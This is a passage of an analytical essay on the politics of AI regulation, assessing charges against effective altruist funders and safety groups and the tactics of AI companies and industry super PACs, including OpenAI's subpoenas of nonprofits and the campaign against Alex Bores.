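Three months later, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the agency's objectivity. The story relied on two anonymous sources, and it is unclear how many employees were involved.

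Christiano was plainly qualified. He had run OpenAI's work on aligning language models and helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, appointed him in April 2024 and called the institute's new leaders the best in their fields, according to Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*. His past work for Open Philanthropy and his friendships at Anthropic were good reasons to ask when he would recuse himself, but weak evidence that a donor had bought him the job.

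The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* combined RAND, NIST and Christiano into a single story. It said Christiano put the odds of AI eradicating humanity at a coin flip, but the estimates he published in April 2023 were 46% that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future soon after building powerful AI, and only 20% that most people would die. The article also linked Edouard Harris, co-author of a report for the State Department, to the movement, partly because he had spent years on LessWrong. Harris denied being an effective altruist, as do many LessWrong users.

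Raimondo announced Christiano's appointment publicly, and Alstott gave his recommendations at a public hearing. Except for Alstott's email, this conduct doesn't fit the word "infiltrated", which suggests that people hid who they were.

### Do effective altruists serve China or provoke it?

The *Washington Examiner*, a conservative outlet, first covered the story in November 2025 and has returned to it several times. Its *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show that Matheny, while at the White House, had hired Benjamin Buchanan from CSET. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the controls that keep the most advanced chips out of China. Moskovitz, CSET's main funder, had invested in Anthropic, which later urged the Trump administration to keep the controls.

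The records weaken the charge in one respect, because they show that taxpayers, not Moskovitz, paid for Buchanan's salary. Georgetown continued to pay him, but the federal government reimbursed it every month. The article reports this and concedes that the tie doesn't show that donors dictated anyone's opinions. Buchanan said that he had followed every ethics rule and that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

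Other articles in the series offer less evidence. *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* notes that Open Philanthropy gave $1 million to the magazine The Argument, and lists headlines from the magazine that were critical of AI. The grant was for journalism about progress and economic growth, and the article gives no evidence that it affected the headlines. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, extended the series' argument to other organisations that warn about AI.

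Erwin's accusation in *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race* is hard to accept given the chip controls. Erwin works for Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes. He compares effective altruists to hippies who wanted America to destroy its own nuclear weapons, and treats their concern for all humanity as a "communist" slogan. He also says that an effective altruist fellow came up with Blumenthal's licensing plan, which is more than Politico had established.

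Writers on the left have made the opposite accusation about the same people. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* argues that the chip controls of October 2022 gave every sign of being directed by CSET, whose members had written at length about using exports to hold back Chinese AI. Its account fits the record much better than Erwin's. CSET staff argued for controls and then helped write them, and two of Horizon's own profiles describe fellows who worked on export controls. But "directed" goes too far, since many national security officials wanted the controls for their own reasons.

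Erwin's argument about effects is better. If rules slow American companies and Chinese ones face none, Huawei gains whether or not anyone intended it. Supporters of chip controls can reply that the controls are meant to prevent this. Domestic rules and chip controls are also more compatible than either critic allows, because someone who thinks the race itself is dangerous may want to slow the leading companies at home and keep the best chips from their rivals abroad.

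### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he said effective altruist billionaires had financed. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced the $1 billion figure in this story to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk. Her total covers several donors, including Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin.

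Weiss-Blatt's billion-dollar total is plausible and may even be low. Coefficient Giving's grants for long-term and existential risks came to nearly half that sum in 2025 alone. Buterin's 2021 gift of cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute was worth about $665 million on paper, so if Weiss-Blatt counted it at that value, that gift accounts for most of her total.

Sacks was wrong to call the money "propaganda money". Weiss-Blatt was adding up what donors had spent to study or reduce existential risk, which includes university laboratories and technical research. As evidence that the propaganda had worked, Sacks cited a survey in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. But the same survey found similar figures in Canada (40%) and the Netherlands (36%), where nobody has claimed that Moskovitz bought public opinion. Matthew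 Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, also told Roytburg that most people's fears are about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about.

The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) gives a higher number. It says the movement has spent billions of dollars on the debate about AI, and cites the Bull Moose Project, a group that supports Trump's agenda, for a total of $5.9 billion over six years. But that total also covers left-of-centre political causes and nonprofit grants, which could include money for malaria nets.

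Weiss-Blatt has better evidence for a different complaint, that the movement hid its interest in AI. Her Techdirt article *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* collects remarks from the movement's own forums. In 2013 Yudkowsky called reducing existential risk "the actual plot" and valued the rest of effective altruism mainly for the people it attracted. Two years later Scott Alexander agreed that supporters of AI risk charities should be "kind of quiet about it" in public. These quotations are damaging and show that some leading figures wanted newcomers to hear about poverty first, but they don't support Weiss-Blatt's conclusion that the founders planned from the start to mislead donors. The people she quotes were arguing on public websites, and a 2019 guide advised members to mention a range of causes so that nobody would feel tricked.

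Sacks had his own interests. His firm invests in technology, and by April 2026 he had left his White House post and launched an AI super PAC, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### Was Humans First a fake grassroots movement?

In March 2026 Humans First, a new group, hosted about 75 people at a Manhattan church to discuss who should control AI. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led the group's left wing. Amy Kremer, who had led Tea Party groups and helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, led its right wing. Half an hour into the meeting, Sacks posted an article about the group on X and called it "a censorship power play". NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that the post got more than 21 million views and that Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, shared it and called the article "troubling".

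In *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published in The Dossier, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel says that effective altruists built the group to win conservatives' support for regulation.

Schachtel was right about who founded the group. Oliver Zhang, managing director of the Center for AI Safety, and a colleague incorporated it in California in January. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* adds that people from the centre had asked around for someone to lead the conservative half, and that a former Tea Party organiser suggested Kremer. Transformer discloses in the article that it gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.

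Humans First's funding is less clear. The centre made the group a loan, which it had not repaid by August. Kremer would not say how large the loan was, and the group didn't answer when Transformer asked about other funders. She says that Moskovitz hasn't given to the centre for several years and that she has taken nothing from him. No one has shown otherwise, but his foundation had earlier given the centre more than $10 million, so her statement doesn't rule out indirect funding.

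Humans First handled disclosure badly. Schachtel noted that its website did not name the founders. An organiser, Jeremy Ornstein, told NBC about the loan and the centre's role, but only in the week of the attack. A group whose main campaign asked politicians to refuse money from AI companies should have disclosed its own funding on the day it launched.

The rest of Schachtel's case has much less support. The "censorship" charge assumes that AI safety rules will turn into rules about speech, and the article offers no document or proposal from Humans First to support this. The centre also didn't have to talk its conservative members into their views. Joe Allen, who covered AI for Steve Bannon's *War Room* show, was describing his beliefs as "Humans First" by May 2025. He thinks the doomers exaggerate, and he objects to transhumanism mainly because he sees it as an affront to God. He told NBC,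 "I have not been head-hunted and stooged."

Kremer says she joined because of stories about chatbots that manipulated children or helped people kill themselves. She told Transformer that until a couple of months earlier she hadn't known what effective altruism was. That may mean the movement had little to do with the group, or that nobody explained the connection when they recruited her. The Center for AI Safety wrote on X that the less influence effective altruism has on AI safety, the better.

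A month after the church meeting, Humans First became a purely conservative organisation led by Kremer. She says the left and right work differently, but Transformer concludes that the attacks played a significant part in the change. Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan movement, left. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in May the group organised a letter from more than 60 Trump allies asking the president to have powerful models checked before release.

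The change did not satisfy the group's critics. In *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien accused it of posing as conservative while using a left-wing network to arrange protests. A Republican consultant claimed, apparently wrongly, that the people in one of its protest photographs were AI-generated. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) quotes a source who said nobody in the group had any influence in the White House.

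Transformer's reporter met more than 30 protesters at a Humans First event outside a municipal building in New Jersey in July. They included Democrats and Republicans who opposed a local data centre, and those the reporter spoke to knew little about Humans First beyond its name. The local organiser learned about Kremer's part in the January 6 rally from a journalist that day. The protesters' anger was genuine, but Humans First can't count them as members.

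Humans First therefore partly fits the definition of astroturfing, because professionals planned and financed it, then presented it as a movement of everyday people without identifying themselves. But the public concern was genuine. Half of Republicans told Pew in 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about AI. By August, Transformer was describing Schachtel as a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group on the opposing side. If that connection already existed in March, Schachtel also left out relevant information.

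### Why the concern is reasonable

Someone who rejects all of Sacks's claims can still worry about how much AI policy work depends on one foundation. Bordelon told Schreckinger that think-tank researchers who doubted the focus on extinction were reluctant to say so publicly because Open Philanthropy paid for so much of the field. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quotes a biosecurity researcher who called the movement's presence in Washington "an epic infiltration" and asked for anonymity out of fear of the movement's funders. Nobody can count the people who kept quiet, but the named critics in Politico's reports tended to work at universities and watchdog groups, where they had less to lose by speaking publicly.

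Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden administration's blueprint for AI rights, worried that Congress would make one serious attempt at AI rules and then move on. He thought it therefore mattered a great deal who set the agenda in 2023.

Critics also suspected a financial motive. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's head of AI policy sat on the company's board. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licences would protect big companies from smaller rivals. Open Philanthropy answered that the rules would burden only those big companies. A financial motive doesn't fit the facts very well, because Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing, and Moskovitz promised to give away any profit. He moved his stake, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025.

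### Is this how Washington normally works?

Horizon's defenders point out that outside organisations have paid for congressional fellows for decades. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society, placed more than 270 scientists and engineers across the government in 2023. Six of them belonged to a new AI group that got about 35% of its money from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. A former Microsoft executive who also advised OpenAI had proposed the group, according to Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*. Two of Schumer's three senators each had a fellow from this programme and one from Horizon. A philanthropy belonging to Google's former chief executive indirectly paid science policy staff at the White House, according to Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*.

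Companies also have ways to influence policy that don't involve fellows. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a technology industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet Google, Nvidia and others while Congress was preparing an AI bill. OpenAI has hired 22 former Biden officials, according to the Revolving Door Project.

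So Horizon was not unusual, which is a good answer to people who call it a plot. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, had a different objection that this does not address, because he criticized Horizon and the industry-funded fellows on the same grounds. Congress depends on such fellows partly because it closed its own technology assessment office in 1995. Still, a better arrangement is possible. TechCongress, a similar fellowship, stopped taking corporate money and is wary of applicants who want to work only on AI.

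The other common reply is that industry spends far more on lobbying. That was certainly true at first. The two safety nonprofits that registered lobbyists in late 2023 spent close to $100,000 each in three months, according to Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*. Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI and other technology companies spent $50 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to a figure from the campaign group Issue One cited by Quartz. *The Influence Machine* reports that technology companies with major AI operations spent over $100 million in all of 2025, compared with about $5.5 million in disclosed spending by safety PACs.

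Those totals exaggerate the gap, because large technology companies also lobby about taxes, privacy and competition. The totals also leave out grants to think tanks, which receive most of the safety donors' policy money. Coefficient Giving's spending on long-term risks in 2025 was more than four times the industry's lobbying bill, though much of it paid for technical research rather than policy work.

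The gap in election funding between the AI industry and safety groups has narrowed quickly. Leading the Future, the main industry super PAC, has had about $140 million to spend, some of it on attacking candidates who favour regulation. Its main opponent, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Public First Action doesn't disclose all its donors, so the complaint about hidden money now applies to the safety side's election spending as well. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the industry group received no new donations in the third quarter.

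The gains that safety donors' money bought in Washington did not last. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reported in 2024 that Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who had been "freaked out" by advanced AI a year earlier, said he needed to know what the threat was before he would legislate. Congress never passed Blumenthal's licensing plan, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

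## How have AI companies and industry-funded groups treated their critics?

Congress posed little threat to AI companies, but critics had some power over the companies and their investors in OpenAI's boardroom, the California and New York legislatures, and the courts. The companies and investors responded to these critics with press articles, lobbying, subpoenas and campaign advertisements.

### Helen Toner and the firing of Sam Altman

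On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

Two of the four OpenAI board members who fired Sam Altman had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before she joined CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy largely funded. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, was a trustee of Effective Ventures in Britain. The other two were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Neither was known as an effective altruist.

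Because the board gave so little explanation, other people offered their own. Vinod Khosla, whose firm was an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". The *Wall Street Journal* published an article on how a "fervent belief" had contributed to the crisis.

The criticism of Toner had some basis. A month before the crisis at OpenAI, she had co-written a paper that compared the launch of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot, and Altman had complained to her about it. During the crisis she reportedly told OpenAI's executives that letting the company fall apart could be consistent with its mission. OpenAI was a nonprofit whose charter put its duty to humanity ahead of its investors, so a director had to be able to say this, even though it sounds fanatical.

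Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for the few days Altman was away, was the first person to contradict the theory. He wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. OpenAI then hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings. According to that summary, WilmerHale concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and that worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not driven their decision. It also concluded that his conduct had not required them to remove him.

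On a podcast that May, Toner said the directors had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about safety procedures. She also alleged that, after her paper appeared, he had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Altman said he disagreed very significantly with her recollection, and the new chair, Bret Taylor, pointed to WilmerHale's findings.

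More evidence emerged because Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had fallen out with the company, sued to stop it from becoming a for-profit. *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (Eslinger, 2025) reported that a magistrate judge had ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about Altman's dismissal. That October, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of his material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year.

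Sutskever also recalled that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. This is the best evidence for the theory that effective altruists were trying to take over or wreck the company. But it is one man's memory of a conversation after the firing, so it can't explain the firing.

The theory drew the wrong conclusion from a true fact about two directors. The director who built the case against Altman came from outside the movement, and his complaints were about honesty. It was fair to mention Toner's background, since she had power over an important company, and Khosla's stake in OpenAI was public knowledge. There is no good evidence that the charge was coordinated, and the board's silence and a fashionable explanation are enough to account for it. The charge was an understandable error in the first week, but it became harder to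 excuse after March 2024, when OpenAI's own inquiry had ruled out the motive it depended on. The directors deserve some of the blame, because they fired the best-known executive in AI and barely explained why.

### What opponents said about SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most expensive AI models. In its final form it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and adapted versions of them that cost more than $10 million to produce. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut down the models they controlled, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, as did Encode, a small nonprofit founded by a teenager.

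Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, warned in June that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how others might misuse their software. At the time, the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. But perjury means deliberately stating something you know to be false, so an honest developer who failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed a crime. Wiener made this point in an open letter to Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and later removed the perjury clause.

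Many opponents also said the bill would crush small start-ups, though few start-ups could spend $100 million on training a single model. This worry made more sense in the spring, before Wiener added that cost threshold.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Fortune* in August that the bill would require a "kill switch", and that programmers would hesitate to build on open models if someone else could delete them. By then the bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, not those that others had downloaded. The article did not mention that Li had recently founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz.

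Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener predicting that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and argued that Congress should set the rules instead. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so a company could not avoid it by moving its head office to Texas.

There were serious arguments against the bill that did not depend on these claims. Nobody knew what a court would count as "reasonable care" for such a new technology. A company that published an open model might have been liable for harm done by a version it had never seen, and its lawyers might well have told it not to publish. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democratic members of Congress from California opposed the bill. Anthropic gave tentative support to an amended version, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he feared it was too broad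 and would stifle innovation, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Newsom also complained that a model's size is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

The jail and kill-switch claims were false or badly misleading, but they weren't smears, because they were about a bill and not anyone's character. Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied openly and had an obvious interest, since both make money from AI start-ups. After Wiener's letter, though, neither had much excuse for repeating the claim about jail.

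#### The charge against Dan Hendrycks

In July 2024 the technology news site Pirate Wires reported that Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety was behind the bill, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety. The bill called for outside audits, and critics attacked Hendrycks personally, saying he was lobbying for a law that would bring his company customers.

The facts were accurate and relevant, because Hendrycks was asking legislators to trust his judgement about which precautions AI companies needed while he owned part of a business that might sell them. Within days, he gave up his shares and said he would stay on as an unpaid adviser. He challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to show that their own motives were pure by divesting too, but none of the prominent ones did.

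Hendrycks's answer dealt with the financial motive, but it would have been more convincing if he had sold before a reporter noticed. The critics had interests too. Mike Solana, the founder of Pirate Wires, also worked for Founders Fund, a venture firm with large investments in AI. The conflict-of-interest charge was fair criticism of Hendrycks as a witness, but it had no bearing on whether a $100 million model needs a safety plan. People who used it to dismiss the bill were making a circumstantial ad hominem argument.

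### OpenAI's subpoenas

A year later Encode was supporting another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which required large AI companies to be more open about safety and protected whistleblowers. It had also filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit that supported some of his arguments against OpenAI's restructuring. One evening in August 2025, a sheriff's deputy came to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, and served him with a subpoena for documents, according to Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

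NBC News reported in *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) that at least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received similar demands. They included the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation, a local charity concerned about charitable assets rather than existential risk.

#### What OpenAI asked for

Kwon himself published the nine requests to Encode, and the blogger thezvi reproduced them in *OpenAI #15*, a long and hostile commentary. Six were about Musk, Meta or attempts to buy OpenAI. For example, OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk had helped set up Encode or given it money.

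The other three requests were much broader. OpenAI asked for the names of all Encode's funders, with dates and amounts, and for every document about OpenAI's governance or structure. It also asked for every document and communication about SB 53 or the bill's potential effect on OpenAI, whether or not Musk was involved. Taken literally, that would have included Encode's private messages to legislators about a bill they were still considering.

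The Midas Project had even less to do with Musk's lawsuit. Its founder and only employee, Tyler Johnston, had taken no part in the case, but he had published critical research on OpenAI and organised an open letter asking it to be more transparent about the restructuring. OpenAI asked him to identify his funders and hand over everything he had about OpenAI's governance and investors. He said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had talked to.

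#### OpenAI's explanation and the replies

Kwon called the subpoenas routine. He said that Musk was suing OpenAI for his own benefit, that several groups had backed Musk without fully disclosing their funding, and that it was reasonable to ask whether a competitor was behind them. He also said that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate, that OpenAI had commented on SB 53 but not opposed it, and that the process server had telephoned Calvin beforehand. Ann O'Leary, another OpenAI lawyer, said the groups kept dodging the question of who funded them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

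Musk was certainly an enemy of OpenAI, and he had given one of the recipients, the Future of Life Institute, $10 million in 2015. An organisation that enters a lawsuit, as Encode did, should also expect questions about its interest in the outcome.

But the evidence for the suspicion was weak. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and that its staff had never spoken to him. Johnston said that if asked about Musk's money, he would have happily answered "man I wish". The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year, and its tax return was public. In another case, OpenAI suspected a link to Musk partly because the chair of a critical group lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The company's owners, an elderly couple, had named it after their street's old name.

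Kwon's defence also doesn't cover the request about SB 53. Its wording, "including" Musk's involvement, shows that OpenAI's lawyers had thought about how to ask for his part in the bill, and asked for everything else as well. Lawyers do write overbroad requests out of habit, but a three-person charity has to pay someone to argue about each one. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that this approach might suit a fight between two giant companies but was "really oppressive" when used against nonprofits.

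Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career" that the company's conduct did not seem great. He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI but warned that it must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Toner praised some of OpenAI's safety research but condemned what she called dishonesty and intimidation in its policy work.

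#### Insurance, and what the courts did

Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. After the subpoena, Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer he approached turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. An organisation that publishes accusations against rich companies can hardly operate safely without such insurance, so being refused it may have hurt him more than the subpoena's paperwork did. He told Field that it was "another way of constraining speech". There is no evidence that OpenAI foresaw the insurers' refusals.

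In August 2025, a judge in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI said the court was reconsidering how far the company could look into Musk's attempt to buy it, after seeing how much information OpenAI was seeking. At the end of that month, a magistrate judge blocked further inquiries about the $97.4 billion bid and any role Meta had played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). OpenAI had asked Encode about both subjects, but these orders concerned the wider case and included no finding that the company had abused the nonprofits.

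No court seems to have ruled on that. Encode refused to hand over its private communications, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied to the objection. By October, Kwon was saying that the period for gathering evidence had closed and "that's that". The same month, the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the restructuring with conditions. Fortune (2026) reported that a jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

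On a web page, OpenAI now accuses Musk and his intermediaries of a smear campaign and says there is evidence that he coordinated with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. The page does not name any of the seven nonprofits. If the subpoenas had revealed a payment from Musk to one of them, that page would have been the natural place to mention it.

The test for smears fits subpoenas awkwardly because they are demands, not statements. These subpoenas implied that the seven critics were fronts for Musk, which is unproven for all of them and looks false for The Midas Project and Encode. Even if it were true, it would have had limited relevance, because Musk's money wouldn't have weakened the critics' questions about OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI had an obvious interest, and the demands were clearly coordinated, since it sent all of them. Its intent can't be settled. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's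 *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that advocates thought the subpoenas could damage their credibility by hinting at ties to Musk, but OpenAI may simply have believed that the critics were fronts for him. Either way, it could easily have asked only about Musk.

### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

In August 2025, the month of the first subpoenas, investors and executives announced Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with more than $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that the network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, and the politicians who supported them. It wants one national set of AI rules that would override state laws.

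Its main donors are public. Filings collected in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* show $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The Brockmans gave personally, though the money spent against Bores is often called OpenAI's.

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and a former computer engineer, was the network's first target. He had co-written the RAISE Act, which requires major AI companies to report on their safeguards against catastrophes, and he was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future had opposed the original bill but accepted the weaker version that became law. Newsday (2026) wrote before the June primary that the group never forgave Bores.

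#### What the advertisements said

Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Bores through Think Big, its affiliate for Democratic races. The tracker records no significant spending against any other candidate in the election cycle. The rest of the network's $37 million went to supporting candidates.

The best-known advertisements had little to do with AI safety. Think Big told voters in a very liberal district that Bores had made money from technology used by ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Bores had worked for Palantir, a data company, and says he quit over its immigration work. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's donors, co-founded Palantir.

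The network also argued that Bores was the one who had been bought. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, said that Anthropic, its investors and the "dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Several of Bores's primary rivals made similar claims.

Voters are entitled to know where a candidate has worked, so the Palantir job was a legitimate subject. But mentioning the job without the resignation is misleading, and it is hard to believe that a group with Lonsdale's money chose the subject out of concern for immigrants. The donors disliked the candidate's views on AI, and the purpose was to defeat him by attacking him over something else. That part of the campaign comes close to a smear. The campaign was coordinated, as election campaigns always are, but the network's donors were on the public record.

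#### The money on Bores's side

The charge about Anthropic was more relevant, and partly true. Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, works through three super PACs, one for each party and one for both, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Its network spent about $15 million supporting Bores. Together with other groups that favour regulation, it spent $19 million, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, also pledged $3.5 million.

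Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-leads Public First Action, denied that the group was Anthropic's tool. He said it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave $20 million. But Anthropic is the only donor the group has disclosed, so outsiders can't check where the $30 million came from. The order of events supports Bores on one point, since he wrote the RAISE Act and became a target before the money to defend him arrived.

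#### The result

On 23 June 2026 Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, 39.1% to 35.0%, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* called the result one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive race.

The victory was odd because Lasher had also supported the RAISE Act. On election night, he told both AI companies that he would not take his "cues" from either of them. Carson had said before the vote that his side would win either way. Lasher also had the retiring congressman's backing and $10 million from a super PAC funded by former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so there is no way to tell how many votes the attacks on Bores changed.

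The spending against Bores may have been meant mainly to deter other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal that anyone who pushes AI rules without the industry's input will become a target. Bores had warned of the same thing. If legislators in other states dropped their bills, the $8.2 million was well spent, though there is no way to count bills that were never written. The $19 million from the other side sent an equally strong signal that legislators who push such rules can hope for similar support.

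Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The candidate it spent the most on in a competitive race, a Republican running for Senate in South Carolina, lost. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) also reports that most Republicans either camp supported in the closest races lost, and that Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

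### Groups that need not name their donors

Super PACs must report their donors. Two other pro-industry organisations are 501(c)(4) nonprofits, which US law allows to campaign on issues without naming donors.

Build American AI began in October 2025 as an offshoot of Leading the Future. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) said its job was to advertise for federal rules in place of state ones. By early 2026 it claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people for their contact details, or roughly a dollar a name. Some of these advertisements asked for help to "beat China". Others said Congress "must act now", a statement that someone who wanted strict regulation could easily have signed.

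The group defends the list as evidence that the idea of leading the world in AI appeals to Americans. It did not answer Transformer's questions about how it got the names. The supporters are probably real people, but a name on a form is weak evidence of commitment. Calling the list a grassroots movement without mentioning the advertisements fits the definition of astroturfing fairly well.

In May 2026 *Wired* reported that Build American AI had also paid influencers on TikTok and Instagram to carry its messages. The Tech Oversight Project called these undisclosed advertisements deceptive in *ICYMI* (2026), though it is a campaign group that had worked with The Midas Project against OpenAI. Some of the influencers were left of centre, with audiences unlikely to trust a message from Andreessen.

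Very little is known about Build American AI's donors. Leading the Future had given it $500,000 by the end of 2025. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the group had about $50 million in cash and was starting a campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Public records don't show who supplied the difference. O'Leary's complaint that OpenAI's critics "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their funding applies at least as well to Build American AI, whose parent is partly funded by OpenAI's president.

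#### Innovation Council Action

Innovation Council Action appeared in March 2026 and promised to spend $100 million supporting President Trump's AI agenda. Its public leader is Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff. The White House had reportedly disliked Leading the Future's willingness to support Democrats, and the new group was meant to be more loyal. David Sacks welcomed it as "critical" to the president's agenda.

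Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found that the group had no federal record of election spending by June and that a video celebrating American AI companies had 15 views. A PAC with the same web address had closed without spending anything. The group's spokesperson said that earlier reports about its spending and structure were still accurate and had never been tied to that PAC. The spokesperson attributed the story to the "wishful thinking" of people who had failed to interest other publications in it, though Transformer says that nobody tipped it off.

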